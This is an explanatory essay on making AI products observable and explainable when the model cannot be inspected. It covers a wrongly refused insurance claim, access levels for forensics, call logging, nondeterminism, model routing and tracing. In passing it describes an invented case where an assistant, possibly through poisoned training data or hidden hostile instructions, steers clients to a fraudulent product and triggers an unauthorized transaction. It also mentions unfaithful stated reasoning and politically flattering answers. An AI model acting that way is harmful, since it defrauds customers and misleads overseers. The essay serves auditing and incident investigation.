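# Making AI systems observable and explainable when the model itself cannot be inspected

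## The model and the system around it

An AI product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an automated claims handler consists of a trained neural network and the system around it, which includes written instructions, document search, database connections, ordinary program code, business rules, and people who check or approve the results. Observability, a term from software engineering, is how well someone can work out from a product's records what it did. Explainability is how well someone can give reasons for a result in terms that the person asking can follow and use. Both are much easier to achieve for the surrounding system than for the neural network, and engineers have been recording, tracing and testing systems of that kind for decades.

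Here, the *model* is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with everything around it. A customer, a judge or an inspector deals with a system, and often its owner has never seen the model's internals.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

A large language model is a long calculation that uses stored numbers, called weights. Software first cuts the incoming text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists by the weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this through many layers. The result is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and starts again, so a one-page letter takes several hundred rounds. A *model call* is one use of the model, with one input and one output.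 The *context* is all the text the model receives in a call, including the instructions and any documents.

Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a model's general design, learning procedure and data, while training sets its weights. Kästner and Crook write in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that these weights number in the millions or even billions, and that how the learned structure turns inputs into outputs often remains unknown.

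Someone who has a model's weights can rerun its calculation and record every intermediate number, but this may explain little. Creel makes this point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophical analysis of opaque scientific software. She begins with the perceptron, a network from 1958 that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians can prove what it will and will not learn. A modern image classifier has thousands of artificial neurons. An observer with its weights and a new image could follow each neuron's response and predict the final label, but would not know why the network got the image right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts the same images differently.

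In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Nobody could do this for a large language model. Size matters as much as the type of model, and Lipton notes that a linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough decision tree, also fails the test. Studying the weights one at a time does not solve the problem either because, as Zednik observes, deep networks often learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights. Developers can see every parameter value, yet they are often the first to ask for a further explanation.

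Most people who must answer for a system lack even the weights. Some developers of leading models keep nearly all the details private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes their fear that a leak could expose trade secrets and help people misuse the model. A company that builds on such a model rents access to it, sending text over the internet and receiving text back. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, calls this the most common position in practice. An outside regulator usually starts with even less, perhaps only the outputs that did the harm.

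"Black box" can mean a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her example of a model that is only secret is COMPAS, a commercial scoring tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She thinks, based on its documentation, that people could interpret COMPAS if the company published it. A commercial language model is usually both secret and too complicated. Some developers publish their models' weights, which ends the secrecy and lets a firm run the model on its own machines, but the model is still too complicated to comprehend.

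### A refused claim

The rest of the system includes the operator's instructions, which set the task, tone and limits, and a search component, which picks passages from an index of documents. Tools are programs that the model or the surrounding code can call, for example to look up a record in a database or make a payment. Ordinary code assembles the context, carries results from one step to the next and tests outputs against rules. The system also includes stored data, such as customer records and past conversations, and the people who write the documents, approve some outputs and deal with complaints. It may contain several models, with the output of one serving as the input of another.

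Suppose a customer asks an insurer's online assistant whether her home policy covers a burst pipe. The search component returns three passages. Passage A is from the current policy wording, which covers burst pipes. Passage B is from the wording the insurer replaced last year, which excluded them. Passage C is from an internal guide to handling claims. A database lookup then returns her policy's start date, which is after the wording changed, so passage A applies. The software puts the question, the three passages, the date and the company's instructions into one context and calls the model, which drafts a refusal citing passage B. The draft passes a phrase check, a few lines of ordinary code that look for forbidden expressions and for the paragraph on how to complain, and the insurer sends the customer an incorrect letter.

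The system went wrong because an outdated document was still in the index. Nobody had removed it when the new wording came into force, the search component did not filter by date, and the phrase check did not test whether the document was still in force. An engineer can establish all of this from the insurer's own files and act on it the same afternoon by deleting the old wording, filtering the search by policy date, or adding a check that the cited document was in force.

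It is still unclear why the model based its answer on passage B. Passage A was also in the context, a few lines away, along with the start date, so the model had what it needed for the right answer but produced the wrong one. Perhaps B's wording was closer to the customer's question, or perhaps B came first. The insurer's files can't show which guess is right, because the choice happened inside the model's calculation. A *system explanation* describes how the parts passed information along and where that went wrong. A *model explanation* would give the reason this network, given this context, produced a refusal based on B.

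Whether the missing half matters depends on who wants the explanation. Zednik builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for whom a system is opaque only relative to a person who, at a given time, does not know all the elements relevant to what they want to explain. In Zednik's example of a bank's loan-scoring system, the clerk who types in an applicant's details, the employee who makes a decision based on the score, the applicant, the engineers and the outside examiner all need to know different things. For many of them, seeing the weights would not provide that knowledge. The insurer's customer needs the clause, the reason it does not apply to her, and a way to have the decision changed, while the engineer needs to know about the index.

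### Algorithm, code and run

Creel makes this division more precise by distinguishing three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel argues that each kind can exist without the others, whereas earlier philosophers of computer simulation had expected that having one would mean having another.

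Her cases come from science. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a large astronomical project, computed the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though the algorithm was well known. In telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt the data, and reading the algorithm or code would not reveal that this had happened on a given flight. A further case is close to the insurer's. Scores that predict reoffending often draw on arrest records, and where police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the bias enters with the data, though the program and algorithm may both be correct.

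The insurer has structural transparency for the code it wrote, including the phrase check. It also has run transparency for the steps it operates itself, provided it kept the records, but not for the rented model, because the hardware and the exact version of the model belong to the provider. Nobody has functional transparency for the model, since nobody can state the rule by which it weighs one passage against another. Creel holds that a single form of transparency can be enough for a particular goal, and run transparency is enough for correcting the letter. She also cautions that being able to follow one path through a program may depend on the luck of having picked an easy one, and is no substitute for understanding the whole program. A complete record of the refused claim therefore explains that letter but not how the assistant works in general.

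*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues in Meta's AI division, proposes a way to describe the assistant in general. Developers already publish "model cards", short fact sheets about a single model, and "datasheets" about the data used in training. Procope and colleagues point out that a service such as the ranking of posts in a feed combines several models with ordinary routines and human reviewers, and that fact sheets on the individual parts don't describe how data moves between them. Their System Card opens with a diagram of the components and links to details of each, including a summary of how the human reviews perform. It can also show step by step how the system handles an actual input, and readers can change the input to see how the response changes.

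The insurer's regulator would have learned from a card of this kind that the assistant searches an index before it writes, which is the right place to start looking, but the card would not have contained the letter. Procope and colleagues acknowledge that staff prepare the cards largely by hand, while the underlying models are constantly retrained and replaced. A System Card can therefore go out of date, just as passage B did. A good description of a system is also a security risk because it helps people who want to attack it, so they propose giving different readers different levels of detail.

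### What happened, what had an influence, and what gives support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on how to trace systems in which a language model plans and uses tools. It divides a question such as "Why did the assistant refuse?" into three: what happened, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it.

The first concerns events, such as the search returning A, B and C, the lookup returning a date, the model producing a draft, and the draft passing the check. *Influence* is counterfactual. B influenced the letter if removing B from the context would have changed the letter or the chance of the model writing it as it did. A source *supports* a claim if its content warrants the claim, whether or not the model used the source.

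The three do not always occur together. A tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, as Wang and colleagues remark, and a false item in a system's stored memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. In the refused claim, passage A supported the opposite answer but apparently had too little influence to produce it. Passage B no longer applied, but its text does support the sentence "burst pipes are excluded", so a checker who compared only the letter and the cited passage would find them in agreement. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate relation, invalidation, and note that recognizing it requires knowing which document has authority and from what date, as well as reading the two texts. For the insurer, that information was in the policy record and the dates of the two wordings.

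Different questions need different kinds of evidence. An *instrumented record* is written by the surrounding software as a step happens, such as the search component's list of the passages it returned. A *declared record* is the model's own account of what it did, such as the letter's citation of B. An *inferred link* is a relation that a person, another model or an experiment establishes afterwards. "B tipped the decision" would be an inferred link if somebody tested it.

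Wang and colleagues rank declared records as the weakest of these. A generated citation may not support the sentence it is attached to, and a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an item it never mentions. The same goes for *stated reasoning*, the text that many models write before or beside an answer as their reasoning. It is another output of the model, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. Influence can hardly ever be read directly from a log. To establish it, somebody has to rerun the step with something removed, inject a fault, or track how the information flowed. An instrumented record can prove that a component produced a message, but whether the outcome would have been different without that message is always an inference, so a statement that one component is responsible for a failure should be labelled as an inference.

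By this standard, even the tidy system explanation of the refused claim is partly inference. It is on record that the old wording was in the index and reached the model. The letter would very plausibly have been right without that wording, but this remains an inference until someone removes B and runs the call again, preferably several times, since a model can give different outputs for the same input.

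### Who holds what

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. *White-box access* means having the model's internals, which include the weights and, in the fullest case, the training data and training records. *Grey-box access* means having deployment records, such as logs, instructions, the document index and tool-call traces, but not the internals. *Black-box access* means seeing only inputs and outputs.

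They follow one invented incident through all of these. A financial firm runs an assistant on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorized transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the search index, hostile instructions hidden in text the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm can compare its logs, instructions and retrieved documents and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour, using evidence that nobody else has. The regulator sees harmful outputs and has to reason from probing and substitute models, so its conclusion deserves less confidence.

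The levels are idealized, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun present them as such. A real investigator may have the logs but not the instructions, or the weights but not the training data. Access can also change by agreement or by order. For example, a regulator who obtains the insurer's search logs moves from black-box to grey-box access, even though the model is unchanged. Researchers also use the terms differently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the model's insides, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and they class deployment records as "outside-the-box" access.

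### Whether explaining the system is enough

For the refused claim, an account of the system provides most of what accountability requires. The customer can contest the decision, the insurer can repair the index, and a regulator can ask how many other letters cite a withdrawn wording, all without an explanation of the model's internals. Proposals for decision provenance (records of how data flowed into a decision) and for reviewability (records that let an outsider examine the whole process) rest on this idea. Two papers from early 2026 supply some of the reasoning. *From Features to Actions* argues that when a system retrieves documents, explaining an output requires tracing how the retrieved evidence influenced it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, whose subtitle calls for "system-level accountability", warns that a model's fluent rationales may not reflect the computations that generated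 the output. Questioning the model further does not solve this problem, because the explanation then depends on the course of the conversation, and another questioner may get a different one.

Rudin would say this is not enough for decisions with serious consequences. The usual explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so the imitation must be imperfect. One that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which. Even an imitation that matches the outputs can misdescribe how the original works. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks that conclusion did not follow, because COMPAS may rely on age and criminal history, which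 are correlated with race in the data. She recommends building models that people can read from the start, and she denies that such models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. She suggests a possible rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

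Rudin makes her accuracy claim most firmly for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as ages and counts of offences. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into the model without losing accuracy. An insurance assistant has to read and write free prose, which a list of three rules cannot do. Lipton adds two cautions. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense, because rule lists and linear models become harder to understand as they grow. Giving up predictive power for transparency can also defeat the larger purpose, as when a hospital chooses a model that doctors find easier to trust but patients do worse under it.

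Rudin's advice still applies despite these replies, because much of the insurer's problem is structured. A start date determines which wording applies, and a table shows whether that wording covers a burst pipe. The insurer could use the model to read the customer's message and phrase the reply, and leave the decision to a few rules that a claims manager can check. Rudin's logical objection also applies to less than it first seems to. It covers any after-the-fact explanation of why the model used passage B, but not a log entry showing that the search returned B, because the entry records an event and doesn't imitate the model. Her case against trusting such explanations extends to the reasons a language model gives for its own behavior, which Casper and colleagues also report are usually unfaithful.

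Casper and colleagues accept that testing from outside finds faults, but they object that it misses others. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to choose, and their choices bias the results. A developer who knows the tests can patch the tested answers and leave the underlying flaw. An outsider also cannot examine the components separately. Someone who typed questions into the insurer's assistant all week could collect wrong refusals and still not know whether the search, the model or the phrase check caused them.

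An auditor with access to a model's internals has more evidence to work with. For example, a model might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Black-box testing can only collect examples in which the model did not do this. Finding that no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal state would be stronger evidence, since the model can hardly adapt to something it does not represent. Kästner and Crook describe a real case in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A method that highlights the influential part of the image would have pointed to the note, which everyone could already see, without explaining why the note influenced CLIP more than the apple did. Researchers found the explanation inside the network,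 in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this let people predict how CLIP would behave with other labels.

The insurer lacks that last step. Deleting B fixes this letter and all letters like it. But if the model has a general tendency, such as following whichever passage most resembles the customer's phrasing, the next pair of conflicting documents will trigger it again, and the insurer could not have predicted that from any file on the burst pipe.

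*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outside testing, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, its results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice, and it carries fewer of the risks of handing over internals. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. To reduce the risks of sharing internals, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through a controlled interface without copying the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors.

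The sceptics have the stronger case on the state of the science, at least against the Casper paper as it stood in January 2024. It calls the methods for reading a network's internals imperfect and describes thorough analysis at scale as an open challenge. The CLIP result explains one quirk, and nobody could have promised the insurer a similar explanation for its refusal, even with access to the weights. Much of what Casper and colleagues ask for also lies outside the model: code, documentation, training data, details of the deployment and the findings of internal tests, which help auditors to design better tests and trace faults to their source. Advocates of system explanation want largely the same material.

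For the refused claim, the means of explanation divide up as follows.

| Question | The system's records | Running it again with a change | The model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which passages reached the model? | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Which wording applied to this customer? | Yes, from the dates | No | No |
| Would the refusal have gone out without B? | Only a strong hint | Yes, as a matter of probability | Perhaps |
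| Why did the model follow B with A beside it? | No | Partly: which features of the passages matter | In principle, with methods still incomplete |
| Will it follow outdated text in future? | Only by counting past cases | For the cases someone tries | The best hope for cases nobody has tried |
| Did something in training cause this? | No | No | Perhaps, if the training data is there too |

The "yes" entries under the system's records assume that the insurer's software saved the right things at the time. If it kept the letter but discarded the list of passages, anyone reviewing the case later could tell only that the assistant cited an old wording, and couldn't tell whether A had ever reached the model.

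## Recording a model call so that it can be run again

Suppose the insurer had saved only the customer's question and the letter it sent her. An investigator would see a wrong refusal that cites last year's wording. The search might have missed passage A, or it might have returned both wordings and the model followed the wrong one. The date lookup might have failed. The model might have received no passages and reproduced the old wording from its training data. Each fault needs a different repair, and the investigator could not tell from the two saved documents which one had occurred.

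A useful record of a model call includes everything that could have changed the output, and the surrounding software has to write that record when the call is made.

| What to save | What the insurer could not establish without it |
|---|---|
| The assembled context, word for word | Whether passage A and the policy's start date reached the model, and whether the software cut anything to make the text fit |
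| The system instructions and their version | Whether somebody has since reworded the instruction on which documents to prefer |
| The exact model version | Whether a later test uses the model that wrote the letter |
| The sampling settings and seed | How much chance the software allowed in picking the words, and which random draws it used |
| The state of the document index | Why the search found B, and which other outdated documents it could have found |
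| The tool definitions and results | How the software described the database lookup to the model, and what the lookup returned |
| The routing decision | Whether a substitute model answered |
| The output, before and after the phrase check | Whether the model or later code produced a given sentence |

The rows overlap, since the context already contains the instructions and passages. The full text is still needed because the code that joins these parts may change, so the context might not be rebuilt correctly from them later. The separate version numbers let the insurer find every other letter it wrote under the same instructions or from the same index.

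Someone also has to copy the search index before anyone repairs it. Deleting the old wording in response to the complaint fixes future letters, but without a copy, nobody can check what the search had to choose from.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's working memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the most fleeting layer to the most durable:

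1. Accelerator memory, which holds the intermediate numbers of the calculation on the specialized chips that run the model.
2. The assembled context.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the computers that run the surrounding software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document index, which lasts but keeps changing.
7. Saved traces of tool calls, and whatever the assistant stores as its own memory.
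8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it.

The top layer can vanish before a request has finished, and keeping it would take a lot of storage. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the intermediate results that the chip holds for reuse take about 130 kilobytes per *token*, one of the short pieces into which software cuts text. For a context of 5,000 tokens, they would take about 650 megabytes, while the text itself would take roughly 20 kilobytes. Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute results very close to the originals, so it is better to save the context. Logging the context moves it from the second layer to the fifth.

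The most stable evidence on the list usually belongs to someone else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, because the party first affected by an incident is often least able to reach the evidence that could best explain it. In their invented case of the assistant that promoted a fraudulent product, the provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm that ran the assistant can only show that the suspect document in its index does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. Even the model's weights would not have led the firm to the training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, points out that a model's weights contain no links back to the data that shaped them, and that the major developers keep the origins of that data secret.

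The inversion matters less for the burst pipe, because the decisive evidence is in the second and sixth layers and the insurer controls both. The customer, who suffered the error, has only a letter.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even a complete record may not reproduce the letter. The first reason is that the software, by design, draws each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A number called the *seed* starts the random sequence, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so chance should play no part.

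A model can still give different answers to the same request at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, letting each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

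A repeated model call can give a different result if its additions happen in a different order, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model call involves an enormous number of such sums.

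Thinking Machines Lab found that results vary mainly because of how servers batch requests. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical results down to the last bit. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the programs on the chip split up each sum. A chip might add four numbers as (a+b)+(c+d) when there are few requests and in sequence when there are many. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer controls or sees.

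This explanation does not cover every installation. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt with no other requests in the batch and still got different answers from a common chip, the NVIDIA H100, under its default attention software. At the 280th token of one run, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the order of the two leading candidates.

Such near-ties are rare, but their effects spread because the model reads each chosen token before producing the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) reran requests to Llama-3.1-8B under realistic load and compared the answers with a reference run. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference and almost none matched after it. Most of these differences may be harmless changes of wording, but not all are. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had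 to write an instruction to a tool, and in two of them the instruction changed when only the other requests in the batch changed. That rate, one in 94, matters to an insurer whose assistant can authorize payments.

### The price of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the chip programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical, but the new programs were slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new programs, and 42 seconds after further work on them.

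SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have since adopted the approach. The slowdown has varied with the set-up. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team brought the overhead down to about 34 per cent, and Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24 to 36 per cent of SGLang's throughput on large jobs. They measured a larger loss when one request in a batch of eleven needed an exactly repeatable answer, because all eleven then had to use the slower code. Output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

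In their alternative, the server generates text at full speed, then checks the chosen request in fixed-size blocks, always adding numbers in the same order. If the check gives a different result, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the checked version. In the same test, this system reached 911 tokens a second. The insurer could use a system like this for refusals but not for ordinary chat.

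Two later designs avoid the batch-independent programs by keeping the shape of the work constant. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately and then pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than those programs. Qi and colleagues fix only the layout used for the protected request, and report 2.15 to 2.22 times the speed of vLLM's repeatable mode.

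It is less certain that the production modes work as claimed. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) required every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and random state to give bit-for-bit identical scores at each position, however the server batched, divided or cached the work. vLLM's repeatable mode passed all 784 comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Gemma3-4B, another small open model, every repeatable configuration of vLLM and SGLang that they tried failed at least once in each category of test. When vLLM split a prompt into chunks of different sizes, none of the 90 comparisons matched. Different scores can still produce the same words, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug. Their own engine, parts of which have a machine-checked proof, passed every test they ran on seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes.

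All of these guarantees have conditions. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips stay the same. A record meant for exact repetition must list all of these, but a firm that rents its model cannot see most of them. Repeatability is also no sign of quality. A repeatable assistant with the old wording in its index could send the same wrong letter to every customer who asked the same question.

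### Reading the record and running it again

For most purposes the insurer doesn't need to repeat a run exactly, because it can read the context, passages and output it saved. Re-reading a run requires no model, so it still works after the provider has retired the one that wrote the letter. Re-executing the run, or *replay*, means sending the saved context to the model again. The new output is evidence of how the model responds to that input, but the saved output remains the record of what the model produced the first time.

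If an insurer replays a call in which the model refused a claim and the replay approves it, the original refusal still happened. The random draw, the batch or the model may have differed. If the replay also refuses, the insurer can be somewhat more confident that its record is complete, although one matching result is weak evidence. Repeated replays show how often the model refuses the claim, which is the starting point for experiments on what influences its decision.

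Replaying only part of a run uses less computation, and an engineer often learns more from it. The phrase check is ordinary code, so the saved draft should pass it again; if it fails, someone has changed the check. An engineer can also test a new search filter by running the customer's question against the saved index. For calls to outside tools, the replay should use the saved results instead of making the calls again, because the policy record may have changed and repeating a payment instruction could pay somebody twice.

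### Which model answered

Replay also assumes that the insurer can call the same model, which a product name does not guarantee. Providers often offer a moving alias, a name that always points to the latest release. According to *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026), Google says in its documentation that it will give notice before the version behind such a name changes, and it recommends a fixed version for most finished products. The insurer can call a fixed version only until the provider retires it.

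A request can also go to a different model. Several current Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can arrange for another model to answer it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic says its own apps notify users of the switch and label the model that answered. In the programming interface, the response carries a marker at the point of the switch, but Anthropic warns that later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute without a marker. Software that looked only for markers would attribute those answers to the wrong model. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, avoids this error by recording the model that produced each output, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

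OpenAI has rerouted requests too. Its *Cyber Safety* told developers that work resembling a cyberattack might go to the older GPT-5.2. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as still planning to add notices throughout its coding products. The share of rerouted work can be large. Kilo tested Anthropic's Fable model on coding tasks and found that a different model, Opus, had handled 861 of 5,408 steps, including every step of 53 sessions. Kilo cautions that its tasks trigger the classifiers unusually often.

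A model call is harder to investigate months later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a regulator who has saved transcripts and a version name, then learns that the provider has updated the model. They identify *model-version attestation* as a missing tool. It would be a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions behind it. Without it, the regulator has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

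Schmalbach proposes a more modest record, a *route receipt* attached to each answer. It records when the provider handled the request, whether the model name referred to a fixed version or one that could change, whether a fallback or safety measure was triggered, and whether the answer was complete. It can also list the model requested, the model used, the tools involved, and any cuts to the context. Entries such as "no fallback" are useful because they rule out a possible explanation. If the provider withholds a detail, the receipt must mark it as missing and include a reason.

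His invented example is a legal software company whose summary of a contract leaves out an exception. The receipt rules out a fallback and a shortened context. It also shows that the company used a moving alias, which pointed to a model version from 18 April when the customer's request came in. The engineers had run their earlier tests on a version from 2 March, so they can rerun the contract on that version with the same passages.

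Much of this information already exists but is scattered. Schmalbach reviewed the documentation of eight platforms on 29 April 2026 and found fields for the service level, the web searches or the model that a router had selected, but no single portable record of the whole route. He did not measure how often routes change in live use. His draft format makes the model actually used an optional field, so a valid receipt could omit the fact that an investigator most needs.

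Even a full receipt is only the provider's statement. To count as attestation, it would need some way to be checked, such as a cryptographic proof of which model ran. For the refused claim, the provider would have to vouch for the model and the insurer for the three passages, since the provider knows nothing about the insurer's index. Until such a check is available, the insurer can request a fixed version of the model and save the model name and request number returned with every answer.

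### Storage, retention and personal data

Text takes little space. At 20 kilobytes each, the contexts for a million letters would fill 20 gigabytes. Assistants that work in many steps need more space because each call usually repeats everything that came before. If an assistant makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the full contexts add up to 1.275 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 50,000. Saving each new piece once, along with a list of the pieces in each context, removes the repetition. The insurer can store the index the same way, keeping one copy of every document with the dates on which it was added and removed. It can then work out what the search could have found on any given day.

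Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The insurer cannot rely on the provider's copy, which may be deleted before a customer complains. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic requires requests to Claude Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. If a homeowner disputed a refusal after two months, that copy would be gone. Schmalbach suggests labelling each record by how long it must be kept, with a separate class for records under an audit. The law also regulates retention for some systems.

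A complete record is sensitive, because the customer's message may describe her home, finances or health, and the context adds her policy data. Removing these details interferes with replay, since replacing her name with a placeholder changes the input and may change the answer. The insurer could keep the exact text under strict access controls for a limited time and give engineers a redacted copy for daily work. Schmalbach would set access separately for each field, so that a customer sees a short notice and an auditor sees nearly everything.

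A person's data can be deleted from a log, but Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for removing it from a trained model, which is a reason to keep these records out of training. When the retention period ends, the insurer can delete the messages and keep the version numbers, passage identifiers and dates. It can then still count how many other letters cited the withdrawn wording, but it can no longer rerun the model calls that produced them.

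## Tracing the stages between request and result

A full record of the model call covers only one step in the handling of the refused claim. The insurer's search component, policy database and phrase check are separate programs with their own logs, and each log can mix entries from hundreds of customers. Nobody can follow one request through these logs unless the programs label their entries in a common way.

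Engineers solve this with a *trace*, a linked record of all the steps taken for one request. When the request arrives, the first program creates a long random number, the trace identifier. Each step then gets a record called a *span*, which has its own identifier, a start and end time, and attributes such as the name of a tool. When one program calls another, it passes on the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The second program opens a new span, copies the trace identifier into it and records the caller's span as its parent. Finished spans can reach the central store in any order, because software there groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of steps.

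Google's engineers built a system called Dapper on this design, for services in which one request may pass through many machines, and described it in 2010. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, credit Dapper with showing that tracing can reconstruct a request's path through such services with little overhead. *ExecWeave* is about tracing AI agents, systems in which a model plans a task and chooses its own steps.

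With invented times, the trace of the refused claim looks like this.

| Span | Parent | Step | Seconds | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Handle the request | 0.00–4.20 | Conversation number |
| 2 | 1 | Search the index | 0.04–0.21 | Index version; passages A, B and C returned |
| 3 | 1 | Look up the policy | 0.22–0.29 | Tool name; start date returned |
| 4 | 1 | Call the model | 0.31–3.90 | Model requested; model that answered; temperature; tokens in and out |
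| 5 | 1 | Check phrases | 3.91–3.92 | Passed |
| 6 | 1 | Send the letter | 3.93–4.19 | Letter number |

Span 1 is the parent of all the others because the program that handles the request started each of them. If the search had called a separate ranking service, that call would appear as a child of span 2. An engineer can already rule out several faults from this table, because it shows that the lookup worked, the search found both wordings, and the phrase check ran.

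### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

A tool can read traces from different firms only if those firms use the same names for these attributes. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is part of an attempt to agree on names. Its list of operations includes `invoke_agent`, `retrieval`, `execute_tool` and `chat`, which fit the first four rows of the table. The phrase check and the letter are ordinary code, so the insurer has to name those spans itself. For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends a span name that combines the operation and the requested model, such as "chat gpt-4".

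The conventions require every agent span to include the operation and the provider's name. They require the requested model, the conversation identifier and the seed only when these are available or apply. They recommend including temperature, token counts and the name of the model that responded, and they make the system instructions and messages opt-in. Software can therefore follow the conventions and still omit the instructions and messages, without which nobody can replay the call. The insurer could keep this text in its restricted store and put a reference to it in the span.

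Even a required attribute can be wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one.

Sampling is another risk, because firms often keep only some of their traces to save money. Under the conventions, the operation, provider and requested model should be recorded at the start of a span so that software can decide then whether to keep it, but nobody yet knows whether the call will produce a refusal. An insurer that has to answer complaints should keep every trace, or at least wait for the outcome before discarding any.

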